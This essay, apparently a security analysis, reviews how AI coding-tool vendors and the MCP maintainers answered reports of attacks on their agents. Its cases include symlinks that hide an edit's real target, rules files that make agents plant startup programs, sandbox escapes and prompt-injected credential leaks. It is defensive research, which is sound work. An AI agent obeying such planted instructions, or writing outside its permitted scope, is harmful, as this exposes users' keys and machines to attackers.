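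Wiz's most striking evidence is that Claude's written reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude Code's own settings, while the approval prompt showed only the file's harmless name. Ordinary software presumably builds the prompt from the file name in the tool request and ignores the model's reasoning, so the omission was probably not concealment, though Wiz makes it sound that way by writing, "The agent knew. The user didn't." The vendor is still at fault, because the same software could have checked where the link led. Wiz also carelessly attributes one quotation to Claude Code in one passage and to Augment in another.

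### Whether the click covers the file that changed

Anthropic rejected the report after one day as "outside our current threat model", because the user had confirmed that she trusted the folder and had then explicitly approved a permission prompt there. Wiz answered that informed consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names one file and the edit goes to another, she has only nominally agreed to the edit. Wiz still calls Anthropic's position coherent and doesn't claim to have the definitive answer.

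Anthropic's first reason is the better of the two. As TrustFall showed, the author of a trusted project can attack in easier ways than with a disguised link, and a more accurate prompt would not prevent those attacks.

But Anthropic evidently expects some controls to hold even inside a folder the user has trusted, because it has fixed two flaws that arose while Claude Code was already at work. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes how Claude Code could use a link to read a file that the user had told it never to open. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861*, an entry in a European vulnerability database, describes how Claude Code followed a link and wrote outside the project without asking. The main difference in Wiz's case is that the user approved the edit.

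It's hard to see how the click can make that much difference. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company thought approval prompts could work for Claude Code because its typical user is a developer, who can read a command and judge the risk. That expertise doesn't help if the prompt gives the wrong destination. A developer who reads every word is then no safer than one who approves without looking, so the harm doesn't show that she was careless.

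One good reply for Anthropic is that an edit prompt shows more than a file name. Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor, for example, displays the old and new text side by side. A developer who saw a login key going into a settings file might well wonder why. But an attacker could choose more ordinary-looking text, and the developer would still judge it as a change to the wrong file.

Anthropic reportedly made its argument more bluntly in a later dispute. Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, reported in November that a researcher had found the same problem in the VS Code extension. By then, Claude Code's command-line version showed a link's real destination, but the extension, with more than 30 million installations, reportedly did not. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as "informative". According to the researcher, the company said that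 the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details it displayed were not part of the security control.

If that account is accurate, Anthropic has weakened its own defence, because an approval can show that the user accepted a particular edit only if the prompt told her which edit it was. The researcher similarly asked why the extension shows a prompt about links at all if opening a folder means trusting every link in it. He also pointed out that an attacker could take over a colleague's account and add a link to a shared project after the user has opened the folder.

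Anthropic's engineers seem to take the details more seriously. Anthropic's *Changelog* for late August lists a fix for a flaw that let Claude Code read or write "outside the approved location" if someone swapped a link after the permission check. That wording implies that the user approves a location. In late October, Anthropic also stopped users from approving actions in the recently blocked list that they can't read in full.

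Open WebUI's test of where the defect is would probably support Wiz too, because the vendor's own code displayed the wrong destination, regardless of who planted the link.

### A warning older than the version without it

Wiz lists version 2.1.42 of Claude Code as affected. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a link warning to the edit and write prompts in version 2.1.32. Anthropic said that it released this version on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, and that the warning resulted from an internal review. So version 2.1.42 should have had the warning that Wiz says it lacked.

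Both statements could be true if they describe different things. Anthropic refers to a "symlink warning" but doesn't say that the warning showed the link's destination or appeared for every kind of file. The two companies may also have meant different interfaces, though this is only a guess. Wiz doesn't say whether it used the command line or the VS Code extension, and if the extension lacked the warning in February, as it reportedly did in November, both dates could be right. Wiz could also have made a mistake, such as testing an older version than the one it lists.

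There is circumstantial evidence on each side. GitLab's record of the flaw involving forbidden files is dated 6 February, the day after version 2.1.32, so Anthropic was clearly working on links at the time. But its reply to Wiz on 15 February doesn't mention a warning. If one had existed for this case, the triage team could have ended the discussion by telling Wiz to look for it. The consultant behind clinesec accepts Anthropic's date and concludes that its engineers were ahead of the people answering reports. The omission would also make sense if the warning didn't cover what Wiz had found.

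The published statements therefore don't establish whether a user of version 2.1.42 would have seen where the edit was going. Running that version on Wiz's test project, in both the terminal and the extension, would answer this and show whether Anthropic later fixed something it had refused to call a flaw, as Wiz's account suggests. Even if that version did show a warning, this wouldn't justify Anthropic's reasoning in the refusal, which didn't mention a warning and would apply equally to a prompt without one.

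Wiz and Anthropic agree that current versions do better. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify where a link leads and warn the user before writing to a sensitive file. On 30 October Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude's editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, whatever the user has approved. This protects users better than a prompt does, but it is off by default.

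### SymJack: the same defence at Google and OpenAI

Six weeks before Wiz's disclosure, Adversa AI published Utevsky's *SymJack* (2026), which describes a related attack. A project's instructions lead the agent to request what looks like a routine copy of a video file. The destination is a link to the agent's own settings, and after the next restart the agent runs the attacker's program. Adversa says the attack worked on six command-line tools from Anthropic, Google, Cursor, GitHub, xAI and OpenAI.

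According to Adversa's page, Google and OpenAI, like Anthropic, treated approval as consent. Google declined the report as a single-user "self-attack" and regarded the explicit approval as intended behaviour. OpenAI's bounty programme on Bugcrowd closed it as a false positive, calling the attack theoretical and pointing out that the user approves the copy. Anthropic ruled the report out of scope, citing an exclusion for links that bypass permission prompts, and added that a user who trusts a folder takes responsibility for its contents. Adversa paraphrases these replies rather than reproducing them.

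Cursor also declined, but only because another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw, so it shouldn't count as a fourth refusal. GitHub and xAI had not answered when Adversa last updated the page on 27 May.

Google's answer is hard to reconcile with its response to Wiz. It released its fix for Antigravity on 22 May, and four days later Adversa reported that Google had declined a similar finding in Gemini CLI and Antigravity's command-line version. Wiz's attack used the agent's editing tool and Adversa's used a copy command, but this difference does not affect what the user knew when she approved. Different teams at Google may have reached different conclusions. "Self-attack" is a poor description of a trap that a stranger set, and it repeats the confusion in Microsoft's phrase about "the user's own session".

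OpenAI has a somewhat better case, because the developer has to open a stranger's project, trust it, approve the copying and restart the tool, and most developers know that a copy command can overwrite files. But "theoretical" was the wrong word, since Adversa had supplied working demonstrations. Adversa doesn't say whether it also submitted SymJack to OpenAI's safety bounty, which covers hijacked agents.

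Adversa thinks Anthropic's scope exclusion was meant for shortcuts in a developer's own setup, but concedes that Anthropic's reading also fits the text. The researcher in the November dispute said he could find no such exclusion in the public programme guidelines, so outsiders may have trouble learning what it covers.

Adversa also writes that Anthropic "quietly hardened" Claude Code a few weeks after rejecting the report. Its comparison of versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129 supports its description of the change as a "partial patch" better than its claim that the prompt now shows the real destination. The newer version warned about the project's MCP file but still gave the link's path. For a private key outside the project, the only hint was in the wording of the "always allow" option, where a user who chose "Yes" could miss it. These tests don't contradict Anthropic's statement to Wiz, which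 covered edits and writes, because SymJack used a copy command.

### When a classifier gives the approval

Anthropic itself has lost confidence in approval prompts. It found in its records that users approved about 93% of them, and it treats this as a sign of fatigue. But users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the actions were presumably harmless. A better measure of their care would be how often they refuse harmful actions, which Anthropic doesn't report.

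In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Auto Mode, in which a second model, used as a classifier, reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. By late August some accounts started in this mode by default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and says that from version 2.1.283 all interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code normally start in Auto Mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex that also replaces the user as reviewer, by sending requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a separate agent.

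This removes half of Anthropic's answer to Wiz, because the user still trusts the folder but no longer approves the edit. It weakens OpenAI's answer to Adversa more, because that answer relied on the user approving the copy. If OpenAI's reviewing agent approves the same copy, OpenAI's product made the decision.

A vendor could reply that the user consented by working in an automatic mode. That is reasonable if she read what the mode does and turned it on, but much less convincing if the vendor made it the default and she never changed it. In that case, she has accepted the vendor's judgement about which actions are safe, so the vendor should be responsible for how it makes that judgement.

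Not every wrong decision by a classifier is a vulnerability. Anthropic says that Auto Mode stops about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user wanted. Roughly one in six gets through, which is too many to treat each as a separate flaw. But a classifier, like a person, needs accurate information. If the software describes an edit as a change to a harmless settings file, the classifier may approve it for the same reason a developer would. A report showing that the software gives the classifier the wrong destination for an edit would describe a specific defect that the vendor can fix.

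Accurate information won't be enough when the user has been tricked into making the request. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out stored credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences rely on what the user appears to want, and the employee had typed the instruction herself. Only limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach would have stopped it. Judged only by who gave the instruction, this was the employee's error, but Anthropic describes the episode under the heading "Risk we missed".

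Outside attackers also remain a problem. The research institute AI Now reports that prompt injection made coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run hostile code while checking other people's software for security problems.

Anthropic still recommends Manual mode, in which Claude asks before most edits and commands, for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, which includes a stranger's project. A developer therefore has to know to switch modes before starting work on one. If she does so in the VS Code extension, and the November report is right, she gets the prompt that doesn't show where the link leads.

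## Google Antigravity: a report closed as intended behaviour and then reopened

Developers who distrust automatic approval can choose stricter settings, but those settings don't always work. Google released Antigravity, a coding tool built on VS Code, on 18 November 2025. According to Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), the AI security company found within a day that a hostile project could leave behind a program that ran every time the developer later started Antigravity. The article also advertises Mindgard's own technology, which it credits with the discovery.

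A rules file in the project led the agent to replace one of Antigravity's settings files with one that started the attacker's program every time Antigravity launched. The agent follows such rules on every message, so the developer only had to type "hi" to trigger the attack. From then on, the program ran even when she opened no project, and reinstalling Antigravity didn't remove it. The harm was a steered action, but Google could also call it authorised, because she first had to say that she trusted the project.

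### Six days in November

Mindgard reported the flaw on 19 November, and the next day Google said it was investigating. On 21 November Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". In the accompanying message, Google gave a different reason, "we already know about this issue", linked to a page of known issues in Antigravity, and said that only the first report of a flaw could earn a reward. Mindgard replied that its finding wasn't on the page, and Google reopened the report the same day.

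On 25 November Mindgard noticed that Google had widened the page's scope, and published its article. Late that day Google wrote again, asking which setting Mindgard had chosen for reviewing the agent's work. Mindgard replied that the attack succeeded even under the strictest one. Google also said that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. It initially judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward, though a panel would still consider it.

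Mindgard concludes by accusing Google of leaving the flaw "deliberately unmitigated", although its timeline shows that Google had reopened the report four days earlier. Six days was also little time for a fix. In Mindgard's defence, it had found no setting that stopped the attack, so users could protect themselves only if they knew about the flaw and checked the settings file by hand.

The final outcome is unclear. Mindgard's formal disclosure record (*Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution*, 2025) and an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities (AVID, 2026) give neither a fix date nor the panel's decision. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for the security firm Pillar Security, reports that by July Antigravity's file-writing tools refused to write outside the project. If that includes the tool Mindgard used, Google has since closed this route.

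### What a known-issues list does

The page had two entries, one on data leaks through indirect prompt injection and one on injected text that gets the agent to run commands. Google acknowledged that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement".

A vendor that publishes such a list admits that the weaknesses exist and stops paying for reports of them. This is reasonable in the week of a launch, when many people report the same finding, and it saves researchers from doing unpaid work. The list works much less well as a warning to users, because Google keeps it on a site for bug hunters, at an address containing the words "invalid reports", where few developers would look before installing a coding tool.

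Google also warns users inside the product. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reproduces a notice about data leaks that appears when someone first opens Antigravity. PromptArmor, which monitors AI products for business customers, finds it "extremely implausible" that users will respond by reviewing every action. Antigravity encourages them to run several agents in the background, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask. The trust prompt that Mindgard quotes mentions leaked and lost data but not hostile programs. If users refuse it, the agent never finishes loading.

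Public warnings can also discourage reports. In PromptArmor's attack, hidden text on a web page made the agent collect access keys and code from the user's project and send them out through its browser. PromptArmor didn't report this to Google, because Google had already said it knew about such leaks. But Google's list of known issues, as Mindgard quotes it, excluded the browser agent, so PromptArmor may have had a valid report. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, instead read the list as covering attacks through the browser agent. Because experienced readers understood the list so differently, it was a poor guide to which reports Google wanted.

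### Whether the finding was on the list

Mindgard argues that its finding fitted neither entry. It is right about the first, which concerned data leaks, whereas Mindgard had planted a program that could do anything the user could.

However, one of Mindgard's supporting arguments is weak. It says that the flaw "is not a prompt injection" because Antigravity treats a project's rules as trusted instructions, so the agent was obeying them as designed. But a stranger wrote those rules, and Google's entry covered untrusted input in source code "or any other processed content". The argument also supports Google's position, since an agent that works as designed is showing intended behaviour. Mindgard has a stronger argument in its complaint that one project could affect every later session.

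The second entry comes closer, because injected text did lead to code running. But Google limited that entry to users who let the agent run terminal commands automatically, and asked anyone who had switched this off to "please file a report". Mindgard says it had the setting off when it found the flaw. The setting made no difference because the agent edited a file instead of using the terminal, and Antigravity itself started the program at the next launch. By the page's wording, Google had asked for this report, which may be why it reopened the case so quickly.

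Mindgard's complaint about a second setting is weaker. By default, Antigravity denies the agent access to files outside the project, yet the agent changed one. But according to Google's documentation, as Mindgard quotes it, the agent can also access the application's own folder, though the documentation names the wrong folder. Google could reply that the setting never protected that folder. The mistake would then be in the design rather than the setting, because an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't be able to change what the application runs at launch.

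Google's edits of 25 November don't affect any of this, because they widened only the entry on data leaks. That entry had mentioned leaks through displayed text and images, and Google added "tool invocation" and "other means". Mindgard complains that the edits "quietly reframed" vulnerabilities, but it concedes that the new wording still doesn't cover its finding. Google was more likely responding to other researchers. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, which Johann Rehberger published the same day, describes a leak through a tool that opens web addresses, which fits the phrase "tool invocation".

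Mindgard still has a fair point about the unannounced change. If a vendor can expand its list without marking what is new, a researcher can't show that a finding was unlisted when she reported it unless she kept a copy, as Mindgard did with screenshots.

### Intended, or waiting for a fix

Google described the same weaknesses in Antigravity both as intended behaviour, which means that no fix is coming, and as known issues, which a company normally plans to fix. A researcher called P1njc70r, whom Willison quotes, reported that Antigravity could leak data through images in its chat. P1njc70r says Google was aware of the problem and "flagged my report as intended behavior". Yet Willison understood from the known-issues page that Google was working on fixes, and Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that Google promised public updates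 as the fixes rolled out. A developer should change how she works if she believes no fix is coming, but she might simply wait if she expects one.

The status may only be a standard label, like Bugcrowd's "informational", for anything that Google's security team won't track. Google could also mean that the agent is inherently open to persuasion, but that it can close particular routes for leaking data.

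Willison gave some support to that second reading in a discussion on Hacker News. When another commenter asked why Google didn't simply write code to block access to sensitive files, he answered that agents are far more useful when they can run the code they write, and that such code can read any file. For example, in PromptArmor's test, Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from a file of access keys, so the agent read it through the terminal instead.

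This explains why a block on one tool fails, but it doesn't make the leak intended behaviour. Embrace The Red calls the necessary repairs "relatively simple bug fixes". Rehberger had reported several of the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. Google then licensed Windsurf's code for about $2.4 billion and used it for Antigravity. He guesses that Google's security team was unprepared for the launch.

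At least one listed weakness seems to have lasted for months. In June 2026, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described an attack that combined Antigravity's terminal, its browser and the images in its chat to leak data. P1njc70r had reported the image route seven months earlier. If a known-issues list has no deadline for repairs, a vendor can keep using it as a reason to refuse reports.

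### Whether a bypassed setting makes the difference

A vendor can hardly say that a user authorised an action if she had switched off the permission for it. Google followed this principle when it asked for reports from users who had automatic commands switched off, and again when it later asked about Mindgard's review setting. Reports from 2026 can be used to test whether Google applies the principle consistently.

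Lisichkin (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* that Antigravity's file-search tool didn't check its input properly, so injected text could make the tool run a program. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's most restrictive configuration, because Secure Mode checked terminal commands and Antigravity didn't classify a file search as a terminal command. Lisichkin calls Secure Mode "the exact configuration a security-conscious user would rely on to prevent it". Google accepted the report after 17 days, fixed the flaw five weeks later and paid a bounty.

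Google did less about Pillar's later findings. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes two more ways past Antigravity's protections. On Macs, the sandbox blocked a list of dangerous operations and allowed everything else, which left a way to escape it. In the other attack, the agent wrote a project settings file that the editor later ran, despite Secure Mode. Google placed both among "other valid security vulnerabilities" but lowered their severity because they were difficult to exploit. It didn't patch either, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

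In March, an independent researcher had already described an attack much like the second one. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes Google's request to report such cases. The page lists awards for several other findings but gives no outcome for this attack.

| Finding | Protection in force | Google's response | Published fix date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red: injected text runs commands | Default settings; agent judges which commands are safe | Listed as a known issue | None |
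| PromptArmor: keys leak through the browser | Default settings, including a block on the file of keys | None, because PromptArmor didn't report it | None |
| Mindgard: program runs at every launch | Automatic commands off, strictest review | Closed, reopened, sent to the product team | None |
| ndevtk: agent edits files that the editor runs | Secure Mode | Not stated | None |
| Lisichkin: file search runs a program | Secure Mode, automatic commands off | Accepted and paid | 28 February 2026 |
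| Cohen and colleagues: agent edits files that the editor runs | Secure Mode | Accepted, severity lowered | None |
| Cohen and colleagues: escape from the Mac sandbox | Sandbox | Accepted, severity lowered | None |

The pattern mostly fits. In every case where an attack bypassed a strict setting and Google's response is known, Google accepted the report or at least reopened it. The command attack that relied on default settings stayed on the list of known issues. But there are few cases, and some have other explanations. The search tool contained an ordinary coding error, like the Anthropic extensions that Koi Security tested, so Google would probably have fixed it whatever the user's settings. Google also fixed the misleading approval prompt that Wiz reported, even though that attack didn't depend on a strict setting. And Mindgard's report shows that Google may not read a report carefully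 at first, even when the attack bypasses a setting.

Even when Google accepted a report, it didn't necessarily fix the problem. Google lowered the severity of Pillar's July findings, reasoning that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a hostile project. Google thus treats the user's trust as an obstacle to the attacker, much as Microsoft treats a click. But it is a low obstacle in Antigravity, because users have to trust a project before they can use the agent. The Next Web reports that Pillar objected similarly, saying that trusting a poisoned project is an everyday risk with these tools.

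The settings-file flaw doesn't look especially hard to fix, since VS Code's own agent asks before editing such files, as ndevtk points out. Cursor had a related flaw, in which a project's configuration could run commands outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues report that Cursor patched it and that it received a CVE.

A bypassed setting is good evidence of a vulnerability because it shows that a control failed and that the user hadn't agreed to the result. But requiring one would let vendors avoid blame by offering no controls. Embrace The Red found that Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools, so an attacker could misuse them without bypassing a setting. Under that requirement, the misuse wouldn't count as a vulnerability, but bypassing a faulty approval step would.

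The requirement would also do least for people who keep the default settings, which the vendor chose. Rehberger advises Antigravity users to turn automatic commands off. Google treats a report as a known issue if the user left them on, but asks for reports of attacks on users who turned them off, even if the attacker's text is the same.

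## The Model Context Protocol: responsibility passed to developers and users

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects Claude Desktop's extensions, is a standard that many developers build into their own products. Its maintainers can therefore pass responsibility to those developers as well as to users, whereas Google can change Antigravity's defaults for everyone who uses it. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and in December 2025 donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

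In January 2026 OX Security, which sells code security tools, told Anthropic that the way MCP starts local tools was a vulnerability. Anthropic disagreed, and in April OX published its findings in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

### How MCP starts a local tool

A client is a program, such as a coding agent, that uses MCP servers. It can reach a remote server over the network. If the server is on the same machine, the client starts it as a program and the two exchange text directly, a method called stdio.

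The client's configuration names the program to start and its options. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code in ten programming languages, run whatever the configuration names, with the client's privileges. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) explains that nothing checks whether the command is meant to start an MCP server. If it isn't, the client gets an error only after the command has run. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, calls this order of events the critical failure. But an SDK can't check whether a program is an MCP server without starting it, so any earlier check would need a list of approved programs.

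In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX contrasts two ways of using the SDK. A developer can write the command into her application's code, as Anthropic intended, or let the application take the command from its user. The second way may do no harm when the application runs on her own computer, where she can already run programs, but on a public server it gives strangers remote code execution.

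### Routes and figures

OX describes four routes of attack, but its documents disagree about the fourth. In the first, an attacker uses the settings page that some applications have to add an MCP server and so enter a command, sometimes without logging in. For example, LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to any visitor, and OX found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet. The second route works on applications that accept only a few approved programs. OX got round this limit by using options that make an approved program run something else. In the third, text injected into a coding tool can make the agent edit the MCP configuration.

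The fourth route in the main disclosure is through marketplaces that list MCP servers. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 of them, and nine published it. GitHub rejected it and Cline's marketplace did not respond, according to bdtechtalks. The fourth route in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* is instead through applications that offer only network servers on their settings page but still accept local ones if an attacker alters the request. OX used this route to run commands on the live service of Letta, a platform for building agents.

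The marketplace test shows that directories check their listings poorly, but it is weak evidence about the protocol, because a hostile server can harm the person who installs it however carefully the SDK starts it. The attacks on settings pages are more relevant. In those attacks, the agent's user has usually done nothing, so nobody can argue that she requested or approved the action, and the dispute is between the application's developer and the people who wrote the SDK.

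OX's main figures are 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Only the last is an extrapolation, though some headlines present it as a count. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post on OX's full paper, puts the number of public servers at 7,374, found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The post describes these servers as confirmed vulnerable, but *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says only that they have stdio active, which doesn't mean that a stranger can choose the command.

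The download figure doesn't measure how many applications are exposed to this attack. flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python SDK, and 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, two projects that use it. Together these 152 million downloads probably make up most or all of OX's total. Installing FastMCP normally downloads the SDK too, because FastMCP depends on it, so the sum counts some installations twice. More importantly, an application that uses the SDK with a fixed command isn't exposed. The strongest evidence is that OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers.

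### Whether a launcher is at fault for what it launches

Anthropic told OX that starting programs is an explicit part of how stdio works and that "this design does represent a secure default", as flyingpenguin quotes it. Anthropic considers checking input the developer's job.

The case for making developers and users responsible is strong. A component meant to start programs isn't flawed because it starts them. Most programming languages have a function that does the same thing, and when an application passes untrusted text to it, security teams normally record the flaw against the application. The security firm ARMO argued that stdio is no more dangerous than downloading code or installing a software package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. Developers also chose MCP partly because it works with any program they like.

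Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2023) uses an older form of the defence to answer a report of an attack that begins by modifying the victim's own files. An attacker who can already do that gains little from the supposed flaw. This reasoning applies to someone who has already got into the developer's computer and rewrites her MCP configuration. It doesn't apply to a stranger who types a command into LangFlow's settings page, because he couldn't run anything on that server until LangFlow let him, though that is a reason to blame LangFlow.

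The case against Anthropic begins with how many developers made the same mistake. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes OX's researchers: "Developers are not security engineers". They think it unrealistic to expect tens of thousands of developers to discover the danger separately. If a dozen applications hand strangers control of a server, the SDK probably makes the mistake too easy, even though it works as designed, whereas a single careless application would be its developer's fault. OX adds that the SDK gives developers no warning while they write the code.

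OX claims that a single change to the protocol would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project", but that depends on the change. OX's own tests are the best evidence against one of its proposals, a built-in list of permitted or forbidden programs. Flowise, a tool for building agents, permitted only certain programs and removed special characters, and OX bypassed both controls in a single step. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers can't do what Anthropic asks of them. But a similar list inside the SDK would have a similar weakness, since many ordinary MCP servers run on general-purpose programs that can be made to do almost anything. According to Whatschat, Anthropic made much the same point, arguing that filtering would either break stdio or move the attack one layer down.

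OX's other proposals are better. The SDK could let an application start only servers that its developer had already defined, so users would pick a name from a list instead of supplying a command. Or it could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set an option with an alarming name. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, told bdtechtalks that this would keep the protocol useful. The option wouldn't make an unsafe application safe, and some developers would set it just to get their code working. LangFlow's developers would presumably have set it, because its settings page exists to let people add servers. But each developer would see a warning at the moment she created the danger, and reviewers could search for the option.

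Neither change would take effect immediately. Applications would have to install the new SDK, and those that build commands from user input would stop working until someone rewrote them. This is a real disruption for such a widely used standard, but it would mostly affect the applications with the dangerous design.

Anthropic is therefore right that the SDK has no ordinary defect, but it overstates the protection by calling this a "secure default". It may have meant that a server started through stdio isn't open to the network, which is a real advantage, but the default way of choosing which program to start has no protection.

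### Who points to whom

OX first found the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. It suspected the connecting code by LangChain, a maker of agent software, but then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's SDK. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain told OX that validating untrusted input "is the responsibility of the application author", and FastMCP said that stdio starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". So FastMCP attributes the behaviour to the specification, while Anthropic and LangChain hold the developer responsible. Upsonic, a framework whose list of approved programs OX had also bypassed, added a warning that leaves the problem to its users.

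Other maintainers said that the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX concedes that this protects other users' data, but objects that attackers could still use the servers for free computing power or to hide their own traffic. This harm is smaller than the takeover in OX's headline, and it falls on the operator, who can decide whether to tolerate it.

### Permission to change the configuration

The makers of coding tools had a different defence, because their products have a user who can refuse. Anthropic told OX that the finding was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro presents this as a reply about the protocol, but it makes sense only for a tool such as Claude Code, in which an agent proposes an edit to a configuration file. It doesn't apply to LangFlow, where a stranger can fill in the settings page without anyone's approval.

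OX attributes the same reasoning to the makers of the other coding tools whose configuration it could change, including Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. All of these tools required at least one action by the user. The companies' quoted replies differ more than OX's account suggests. Cursor said that the user must accept the edit. Google called the behaviour a known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon, according to flyingpenguin. That falls slightly short of calling it intended. Microsoft described the behaviour as expected, bdtechtalks reports.

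Windsurf changed its configuration file without asking the user. In OX's test, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from the attacker's website into Windsurf. When Windsurf visited the site, it received different content from what the victim had seen, with hidden instructions. It then added the attacker's server to its configuration and started the server. This behavior received the identifier CVE-2026-30615. OX calls the attack "zero-click". The victim did have to copy the prompt, but had no chance to refuse the configuration change. The main disclosure also lists Cursor as vulnerable to a zero-click attack, but its FAQ says only Windsurf was.

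The contrast gives vendors a clear rule, but the rule treats every click alike, whatever the user was shown. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* notes that Copilot showed an explicit warning, but says that in some tools a user could allow the edit without knowing what was in it. The protocol's own maintainers ask for more than a click in *Security Best Practices*, which requires any client that offers one-click setup of a local server to show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and let the user cancel.

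A user faces the same decision, and needs the same information to make it, whether an MCP server is added by one-click setup, by an agent's edit to a configuration file, or by a downloaded project that brings its own servers. Claude Code's trust prompt, as Adversa found it in TrustFall, would have failed this standard because it didn't mention MCP servers.

### Twelve CVEs and none for the protocol

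The CVE list in OX's main disclosure contains an error. It gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz, two applications by different developers. The advisory gives Jaaz its own number, CVE-2026-30616, and adds entries for LangBot and Flowise. The corrected list has twelve CVEs:

| Product | How the attacker supplies the command | CVE | Fix listed by OX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Settings page, or a hostile web page the victim opens | CVE-2025-65720 | None |
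| LiteLLM | Settings page, after logging in | CVE-2026-30623 | Version 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | Settings page | CVE-2026-30624 | None |
| LangBot | Settings page, after logging in | CVE-2026-54449 | None |
| Fay | Settings page | CVE-2026-30618 | None |
| Bisheng | Settings page, after registration open to anyone | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched, though the advisory still lists all versions as affected |
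| Jaaz | Network request | CVE-2026-30616 | None |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Settings page | CVE-2026-30617 | None |
| Upsonic | Option of an approved program | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning only |
| Flowise | Option of an approved program | CVE-2026-40933 | Unclear |
| DocsGPT | Altered network request | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Windsurf | Prompt injection | CVE-2026-30615 | None |

OX also lists five earlier CVEs that other researchers obtained for flaws of the same kind, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. These CVEs were assigned to the applications that made the mistake, but the SDK function they all call has none.

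Scanners can detect the flaw in LiteLLM because it has a CVE, but they can't detect the same error in an internal application that a company's staff built on the SDK. LangFlow and Letta had no CVE in OX's advisory either, even though OX rated LangFlow's flaw critical. OX says that Letta had patched its own website, but people who run their own copies of Letta could easily miss the problem.

A CVE for the SDK would reach all of these people, but also developers whose code uses a fixed command and needs no repair. It couldn't direct anyone to a safe version unless the maintainers changed the SDK. A warning in the SDK, such as OX's alarming option, would target the right developers more precisely.

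### What the maintainers have changed

After OX's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to advise developers to use stdio adapters "with caution". By July 2026, the MCP project's more detailed *Security Policy* stated that a malicious server can run any code "by virtue of being run" and that stdio "is not a sandbox". It also listed intentional behaviours that don't qualify as vulnerabilities.

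The policy does accept reports of injection flaws in the SDKs, and of stdio problems that an attacker can reach through MCP's network connections. The attackers in OX's reports mostly came in through an application's own settings page, so this probably wouldn't help OX. The maintainers also promise to check whether a flaw in one SDK affects the others and to release the fixes together. OX wanted this kind of coordinated repair, but it starts only once the maintainers agree that something is a flaw.

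*Security Best Practices* lists a malicious startup command in a client's configuration as an attack, which is close to what OX reported. It requires consent for one-click setup but only recommends a sandbox, and it can't force client developers to implement either.

On 28 July the project released the largest revision of MCP since its launch. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the revision requires a stricter authorisation standard and removes some older risks, such as server-initiated prompts. The changes don't affect how a client starts a local program. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company whose analysis SC Media summarises, expected the revision to place more responsibility on developers. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), Kale agrees, based on experience building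 such systems for companies.

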